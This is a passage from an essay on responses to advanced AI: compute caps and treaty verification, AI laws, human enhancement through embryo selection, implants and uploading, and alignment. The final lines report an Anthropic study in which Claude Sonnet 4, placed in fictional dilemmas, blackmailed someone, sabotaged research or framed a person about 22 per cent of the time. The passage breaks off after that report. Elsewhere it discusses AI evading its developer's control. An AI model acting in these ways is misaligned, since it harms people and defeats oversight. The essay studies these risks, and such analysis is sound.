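A conditional ban has much wider support. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed. The institute lists eight Nobel laureates among them, as well as Bengio, Hinton and Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak,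 and politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

The heads of the leading companies have mostly supported a weaker position. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can agree with that statement and still build advanced AI, for instance because they think they will be more careful than their rivals.

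In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for restriction, but other pollsters have found similar unease. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. These answers show that restriction could be popular, but they don't measure how many people would still want it if it delayed cures or let China take the lead.

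The Statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Requiring near-unanimity would allow a small group of determined sceptics to keep the ban in place indefinitely. If a simple majority of AI researchers were enough, many of the voters would work for the companies that wanted to build the system.

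## What the limits would be and whether they could be enforced

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition, but a working law would also have to define what it forbids and give somebody the power to check compliance. Laws setting milder limits would have to do the same. The options, from weakest to strictest, are to make developers disclose what they are doing, submit them to audits, require licences, cap the size or ability of their systems, ban advanced AI until developers meet certain conditions, or ban it permanently. By December 2026, American and European law on the most advanced general-purpose models had gone about as far as disclosure and audits.

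Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so most of the proposals rely on *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. Developers can estimate a model's compute in advance, and other people can check the figure afterwards.

### Reporting and testing

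| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers | Does it limit what they may build? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Only by limits that developers set themselves |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | No |
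| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Register, publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours, summarise risks every quarter | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Much the same as California, plus independent audits | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Monitor models, hire outside auditors, report to a board committee | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, not passed | Stop building superintelligence, pause other advanced AI | Yes |

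The three state laws overlap heavily, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* shows. The largest developers will have to follow all three from the start of 2027, though the Illinois audits begin a year later.

New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes as the risk of a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage. One kind of incident that counts is a model causing such harm by evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers active loss of control but not gradual disempowerment, which isn't a single incident.

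A developer could obey all three laws and still build a superintelligence, as long as it published its safety framework and reported incidents on time. The penalties are light. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6 per cent of the smallest revenue that triggers the heaviest duties. The state's governor, Kathy Hochul, is considering a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). That would go beyond disclosure, because it would affect how developers build their systems.

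In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have the same duties nationwide, but New York presumably couldn't add its shutdown mechanisms.

The Trump administration has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor,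 and have a board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They aren't legally binding, but The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense" to turn them into law.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls a month later, by 31 January 2027. Because the companies hire the auditors and set the standards, an audit may show that a company's controls work as intended without showing that they are strict enough.

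The EU's AI Act has more legal force, but Aguirre points out that it exempts military AI and is hard to enforce against American companies. It also doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. It applies when somebody deploys a system in the EU, so it wouldn't stop a developer from building one elsewhere.

### Licences and liability

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to train or release a model. The closest American equivalent is a voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026, under which the government examines advanced models before their release. The White House drew up a framework for evaluating models that summer but kept the text private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' fears that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Opponents of licensing worry about this kind of favouritism,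 and publishing the rules would make it easier to spot.

Aguirre would base licences on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent by his definition but neither general nor autonomous. A system strong in one property might need a *safety case* before release, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level. If it was strong in two, its developer would also have to register it before training and submit it to independent audits. A system strong in all three would be an AGI. The authorities would have to approve its safety plan before training began, and it would need a kill switch that nobody could remove.

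Laws like this take time. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Aguirre would therefore begin with liability. Anyone who developed a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Judges could also halt dangerous training before it did harm.

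### A high cap and a low cap

Aguirre's scheme also has two hard caps. Training a model could use at most 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any existing model had used in March 2025. Running it could use at most 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because a system that works much faster than people is hard to supervise. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If they trained a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's compute would count too, so they couldn't avoid the cap that way.

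A US agency would keep the first register. Later, an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would receive figures directly from the chips. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them, to keep working. If a developer broke the rules, the governor could withhold permission and the chips would stop. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would have trouble buying advanced chips.

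Aguirre designed the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute cap probably won't prevent a disruptive AGI unless the cap is quite low, so his scheme also needs licences and liability.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a cap a thousand times lower in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the 2025 proposal covers enforcement in much more detail.

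The proposed treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve in writing each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers could use only methods from an approved list for those runs. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the cap. People could keep using them but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

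A country that suspected another of a breach would complain to it, and the accused country would have five days to explain. If that didn't settle the matter, a council initially made up of only the United States and China could order an inspection, demand that the offender hand over chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, even in a country that had never signed. Scher and colleagues argue that this would be self-defence, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

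The ban could end once researchers had agreed on ways to align a superintelligence and had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, but Scher and colleagues think that might take decades.

### A permanent ban

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

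The sponsors' documents differ on what the bill would ban. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. Under the summary's wording, the ban would apply to AI that matches humans without exceeding them.

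The bill may still apply to systems that already exist. It would ban developing or even possessing a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw them. That reading looks right, but the effect may be intentional, since Casar said that the bill would immediately halt some dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people.

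The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, could veto it. Casar now wants a narrower bill against AI that designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. In March, Sanders had also introduced a limit on hardware, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. A hardware limit doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, but developers could keep using the chips they already had.

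### How inspectors would check

The draft treaty has the most detailed plan for checking a cap, which begins with counting chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Officials would have to trace older chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

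The next job is *inspecting data centres* to confirm that the declared chips are there and find out what they are doing, using cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would let people use existing models but make it impractical to train new ones. The IAEA does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

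Aguirre hopes that the chips can do much of this themselves. For example, each chip could sign messages with a secret key, and a monitoring station could time its replies. A chip that replied within 2 milliseconds would have to be within 300 kilometres of the station, because light travels only 600 kilometres in that time. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on. They expect good versions of these mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, and want inspectors on site until then.

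The last job is *checking declared training runs*. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would show inspectors the code and data and estimate the total compute. The inspectors would check that the code used only approved methods. They could ask for copies of the partly trained model and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. They would also need to establish what the chips did the rest of the time. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ cap in 12 days, so a fortnight of unexplained activity at a medium-sized data centre could hide a forbidden run.

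### The line between narrow and general AI

Both plans would allow AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars, but there is no agreed line between narrow and general AI. Training methods transfer easily between the two, since a better way to train a medical model may also improve a general one. Aguirre notes that a system with one of his three properties tends to gain the others as developers make it more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI might include spellcheckers.

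They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft treaty treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This gives inspectors a clear rule, but the rule works only if compute is a good guide to danger.

### How better algorithms weaken a cap

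Compute becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continues, a fixed cap will permit

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times as much effective training after three years. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would then allow a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. To hold ability constant, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²⁵. Aguirre expects such adjustments and would give the agency power to make them.

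Lowering the draft treaty's limit on undeclared chips would be much harder. After three years, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to 0.6 of an H100, so inspectors would be looking for single chips. The compute needed can also drop suddenly. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of 7.2.

Better algorithms also help people who cheat. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each cap, using the same assumption about speed as before. The last column allows for three years of threefold improvement.

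| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years | 14 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months | 4 days |

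Scher and colleagues set their cap below the level they consider dangerous, so one secret breach wouldn't be a disaster. A project small enough to escape notice could break the lower cap within weeks, but at first it would not come close to the higher one. Three years later, 1,000 hidden chips could do in 14 months what would have taken 32 years at the start.

The draft treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of people with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

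One of Scher and colleagues' assumptions also looks out of date. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could mostly ignore what people used them for. OpenAI's agents have since begun to complete many of the company's research tasks. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how models are used as well as how they are trained. That would be far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from everything else people do with AI.

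### Scattered chips and secret projects

A developer might also spread its chips over many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million, and each site would be within the draft treaty's limit. Together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if the connections between them were fast enough. The draft treaty treats chips that work together, wherever they are, as one cluster, and it bans research into training across scattered sites. But inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected. Aguirre proposes preventing such connections in hardware, by letting each chip communicate only with others on an approved list.

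Secret government projects are a bigger problem, because a government could mislead the inspectors or keep them out. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council had unanimously approved the inspection. With only the United States and China on the council, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other could then rely on its spies, impose sanctions or use force. A veto would look suspicious, but a country might also use one to protect ordinary military secrets. The draft treaty also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, which are the most natural place for a government to hide a forbidden project.

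### What people expected in 2015

In their 2015 survey of responses to AGI, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation was unlikely in the near future but still listed it among the most promising responses for the medium term. They also discussed the concern that AGI would be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons.

Regulation did take about a decade to arrive, and it mostly imposes a duty to report. The doubts about regulation still hold for binding limits on what developers may build, although a bill to ban superintelligence would have seemed far-fetched in 2015. The concern about secrecy now looks partly too pessimistic, because developers have built the most capable systems with tens of thousands of scarce chips in huge data centres, which are difficult to hide from satellites or electricity companies. But a spy could copy a finished model, and training could eventually become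 easy to hide if algorithms keep improving threefold each year.

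## Changing humans so that they can compete

De Garis's Cyborgs want to enhance people so that they can keep up with AI, instead of slowing AI down with limits. People could choose or edit their children's genes, connect their brains to computers, or copy their minds into computers. If AI keeps getting better, people would have to keep improving at a similar rate or they would eventually fall behind.

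### Embryo selection and editing

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a *polygenic score*, a prediction of a trait such as height or IQ. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score.

Their gain depends on the number of embryos and the quality of the predictor. If the predictor explains a share R² of the differences in IQ among people in general, roughly half of that variation also occurs among embryos of the same parents. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, so the expected gain over picking at random is

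gain = k × 15 × √(R²/2)

where k is how many standard deviations the best embryo is likely to be above the average of its group. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table gives the gain in IQ points.

| Share of IQ differences explained | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 18% | 2.5 | 6.9 | 11.3 |

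Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, which corresponds to the top row. The essayist Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* found that the common genetic variants such predictors use explain at least a third of the differences in IQ scores, and put the limit at about 9 points.

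Current predictors seem to be weaker. A reader of the magazine Aporia reported that an online tool from Herasight, a company that screens embryos, shows a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula, its predictor would explain about 18 per cent of the differences. This is a second-hand report of a company's own estimate, so the real figure could be lower. All these gains assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, and many couples don't get ten viable embryos.

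Selecting from a hundred embryos gives only about 60 per cent more gain than selecting from ten. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected embryo selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, though gains could build up over several generations.

*Iterated embryo selection* would fit those generations into a much shorter time. Scientists would select the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos and select again. According to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, but making the eggs and sperm is the main technical obstacle. Five rounds at 11.5 points each would add about 58 points, but the gains would probably shrink, and nobody knows whether a predictor based on ordinary people would still work so far outside their range.

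Editing an embryo would change its genetic variants directly. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos in which he had tried to alter one gene, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Raising intelligence would be far harder, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects. Scientists would have to make many changes to one embryo without damaging anything else.

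Even if the technique were perfect, the children would still have to grow up, and in that time computers would improve about 4,000-fold at the rate Hawking assumed. A child from an embryo selected at the end of 2026 would turn 20 in 2047, the year by which the median superforecaster expects AI to outperform top professionals at non-physical work. If "Minimal AGI" arrives before 2028, as Legg forecasts, the child would still be a baby at the time.

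Gene therapy for adults would avoid this wait, but Kurzweil thought it wouldn't keep biological intelligence ahead of computers either. He pointed out in 2001 that electronic circuits were already 100 million times as fast as the connections between neurons. Even if better genes improved the brain, it would still be limited by the speed of those connections.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build *brain-computer interfaces*, devices that let a brain and a computer exchange signals directly. He did so partly because of the danger from AI. He thinks people can't express their thoughts fast enough to work closely with AI because they have to use their fingers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying, "We have a bandwidth problem." He hopes an interface that carried more information per second would let people live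 in symbiosis with AI.

In 2023, Elon Musk aimed to increase the bandwidth between people and machines by a factor of 1,000 or more, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023). El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reported his prediction on 30 October 2026 that, within a few years, output from Neuralink's implant would vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing.

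Sam Altman of OpenAI has a similar hope. In his blog post "The Merge", he wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought people could either start digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to merge with it. According to *Merge Labs* (Rienzo, 2026), he considered merging the best way for humanity to survive superintelligence.

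Altman co-founded Merge Labs to pursue this idea. In January 2026 the company announced that it had raised $250 million, with OpenAI as the largest single investor, at a valuation of $850 million. It plans to connect to neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue. This would matter a great deal for enhancement, because few healthy people are likely to want brain surgery.

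### What implants can do

To fit Neuralink's implant, a surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Software learns to translate the activity of nearby neurons into commands for a computer. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down and used a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. Since January 2024 he has been able to move a cursor by thinking about it.

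Reuters reported that Neuralink had 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants by January 2026. By November there were more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed a trial that could lead to the device's approval, according to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026).

Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, which reflects both how fast and how accurately a person selects targets. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose between 1,024. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reported that one participant reached 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, beating the company's previous record of 10.39. Able-bodied people using a mouse typically reach 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's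 *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

Speech is improving too. *«Телепатия»* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of training, with about six errors per hundred words. Nature Asia describes an academic trial in which a participant communicated almost two million words over 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute.

These gains are enormous for someone who can't move or speak, but the rate of improvement is less impressive for the race with AI. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports a 2017 Stanford study in which the best of three patients reached 3.7 bits a second. Rising from 3.7 to 11.32 in nine years means doubling about every five and a half years. The comparison is rough because laboratories use different tasks, but most of the progress so far has been in catching up with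 people who use a mouse by hand.

### Are the fingers really the problem?

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think Musk has misidentified the bottleneck. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, even though the senses take in about a billion.

A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. The Neuralink participant's 75 words a minute comes to about six bits a second by the same method.

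The fingers might be what limits typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. Competitors study the cube, which has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, then put on the blindfold and solve it from memory. In one record attempt, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. The competitor therefore took in 65 bits at a rate of 11.8 bits a second, even though the hands had little to do.

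| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft (a fast strategy game) | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister's figures in the table suggest that "10 bits" is slightly oversimplified. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, proposes a limit of about 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The difference hardly matters here, because Musk wants a thousandfold increase. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, in which case a telephone would work just as well.

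A better implant won't necessarily change this. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's device can transfer more than 200 bits a second, but a faster channel helps only if the person has more to send. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that much of what an implant could read isn't yet something the person means to say. The brain may prepare a word and then reject it. The person has to choose and confirm what to send, which takes time however many electrodes there are.

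The evidence doesn't rule out Musk's idea completely. All these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, and Jiang accepts that plans or meanings might flow faster inside the brain than people's behaviour shows. Mental images are the most promising case. A witness who can picture an attacker's face needs a long time to describe it to a police artist, and an implant that could transmit the picture would save most of that time. But it would give the witness a new way to communicate certain things without making them think faster.

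The same limit applies to information going into the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on their book's website, that screens already send information from the internet into the brain. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, but a reader takes in at most about 45 bits. To beat a screen, an implant would have to deliver knowledge in the form the brain stores it in, and scientists are far from knowing what that form is.

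Physical skills may be even harder to transfer. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose brain activity is adapted to particular hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Copying that activity into someone with different hands wouldn't make them a pianist, though stimulating the brain might speed up practice.

People would also have an enormous amount to follow. The chips in the earlier training example could write 5.2 million tokens a second, while a person reads perhaps seven. Reading everything would take about 740,000 people, or 74,000 if implants let them read ten times as fast. In practice, people would ask an AI for a summary, as they can without an implant, and would have to decide whether to trust it.

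### Uploading

A more radical plan is *uploading*, or whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to work out how its parts interact and then running a model of it on a computer. If it worked, the model would think and behave like the original person.

Storage wouldn't be a problem. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits each to get roughly 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. That figure covers only the strength of the connections, and a faithful copy might need much more, but hard drives are cheap.

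Scanning is the harder part. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Other researchers turned the diagram into a simple computer model and used it to predict which neurons make a fly feed. Nobody has scanned a whole human brain in anything like this detail, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a brain does, including how its connections change as it learns.

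A successful upload would share some of AI's main advantages, because people could copy it and perhaps run it faster than a living brain. It could still fall behind AI. If a computer had to update each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses 1,000 times a second, and each update took ten operations, one person thinking at normal speed would need 10¹⁸ operations a second. That would take about 1,000 H100 chips, which would have cost around $31 million in 2025, though the true figure could be far higher or lower. AI developers can also use any design that works, whereas the engineers running an upload would have to preserve the person, and each shortcut they took to save computing power might change who that person was.

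Sotala and Yampolskiy report a related argument from Moravec that human minds evolved for a physical world, so an upload that wanted to keep up with AI in a digital one might have to become very unlike a human. Jiang's point about the body applies here too, since a brain that has always controlled muscles and received sensations would presumably need a simulated body.

Another problem is which technology would come first. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain represents thoughts, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before the biologists had finished. Research into uploading could also help AI researchers in this way. If uploading did come first, a million copies of one person might keep control over AI while everyone else lost it.

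### How much of a merged mind would be human?

Some Cyborgs hope that merging will make competition unnecessary, but de Garis's estimates suggest that very little of a merged being would be human. If someone joined a human brain to the hand-held artilect de Garis describes, the brain would do only one part in 10²⁴ of the processing.

Kurzweil partly agreed. He expected brain-computer links to keep pace with AI only until about the middle of this century, and he cited Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological. But since human intelligence designed the machines, he saw them as the next step in the evolution of a civilisation that was already part human and part technology, not as a defeat.

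The human part of a merged mind might keep control by guiding the machine part, even if it did only a small share of the processing. If Zheng and Meister are right, human brains already work a little like this, with a slow stream of decisions guiding a large amount of fast processing for seeing and moving.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that a capable AI, unlike the visual system, might have its own plans. If its goals differed from those of the person it was connected to, the connection would give it a better way to influence that person. If their goals matched, the person could get most of the same help through a screen. Altman's successful merger would therefore still require a solution to the alignment problem.

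Competition could also change what merged people want. Suppose one merged trader lets the machine part buy and sell immediately, while another makes it wait half a second for the human part to agree. The second trader will probably lose money to the first and be tempted to remove the delay. The same pressure leads firms to hand over decisions, but here it acts within a single person.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more extreme version, taken from Bostrom. People might hand over one mental skill after another to external modules that work better but aren't conscious, until nobody was left to experience anything. Those who refused would be outcompeted. They suggest that an artificial extension built on the same principles as the brain might let people keep their original values, and they include merging with machines among the more promising responses for the medium term. But copying the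 brain's design would give up some of a machine's advantages, so the safest kind of merger is likely to be one of the least competitive.

### Competing with AI and making it safe

Yudkowsky and Soares think trying to keep up with AI is hopeless. They compare it to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T, Ford's first mass-market car. Engineers would build a racing car long before they built a cyborg horse that was as fast, though such a horse may be possible in principle. Even a person who could control ten computers by thought could not compete with an AI that controlled a million.

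They still want humanity to enhance itself, because smarter people might find a way to make AI safe. That would be much easier than competing with AI, which would require people to match it for as long as it kept improving. Enhanced people would only have to solve alignment once, before anyone built a superintelligence, and they could be far less capable than the superintelligence itself.

Small average gains are more useful for this purpose because they greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. Among 100,000 children with an average IQ of 100, we would expect about 135 to score above 145. If embryo selection raised the average by 7 points without changing the spread, about 565 would. A field that depends on a few unusual people could benefit a great deal from having four times as many high scorers to recruit from, though a high IQ doesn't make someone a good alignment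 researcher.

However, they might not choose to work on safety. In *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was unsure whether iterated embryo selection would help or do harm. A smarter society might be wiser about AI but might also build it sooner. MIRI thought the work of building AGI was easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe, so a larger supply of brilliant researchers could speed up AGI more than safety. If AI companies paid better than safety institutes, the problem would be worse.

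The plan also needs decades. Embryo selection is the method closest to producing smarter people, but a child selected in 2026 is unlikely to join a research team before about 2050. Iterated selection would speed up the generations of selection before birth, but the children would still need years of education. Brain implants would avoid this delay, but they haven't yet made healthy people better at research. Unless superintelligence is further off than many forecasters expect, people would have to delay it for about a generation to give the first enhanced researchers time to start work.

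## Whether there are other options

Premise 5 allows only three responses: ceding control, restriction and human enhancement. All three concern what society should do about powerful machines, not how to build them. In their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted proposals into three groups, and premise 5 covers only the group about society.

| Group | Examples | Proposals they found most promising | In the three-way choice? |
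| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | Regulation, enhancement, bringing AIs under the law | Regulation and merging with machines, in the medium term | Yes |
| External constraints | Confining an AI, using other AIs to police it | Confinement, in the medium term | No |
| Internal design | AIs that only answer questions, value learning, human-like minds | Designs that are easier to control, in the medium term; value learning and human-like minds, in the long term | No |

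In *value learning*, an AI works out what people value from what they say and do, instead of following a fixed list of rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy put their long-term hopes in the internal design of AI systems, which premise 5 doesn't mention.

### Machines that stay under human direction

The most important omission is alignment. If developers could build AI systems that outperformed people but still took direction and accepted correction, people would stay in control of them, as a general does of an army. Premise 4 would then be false, and nobody would have to make the three-way choice.

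Alignment refutes premise 4 only if the systems are aligned to accept correction, even when they rate their own plans higher. However pleasant the results, building a benevolent AI that ignored orders would still mean giving up control.

Even alignment wouldn't stop people from gradually giving up control. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, thezvi wrote that there would be very strong pressure to hand the future over to an aligned superintelligence, because every known alternative would look worse by then. People can overrule an obedient adviser, but if its advice is always better than their own judgement, they will rarely have a reason to, and may forget how. Alignment therefore directly addresses active loss of control but only partly addresses passive loss.

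### How well alignment training works

Some of the most encouraging results come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional dilemmas where it could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time on average.

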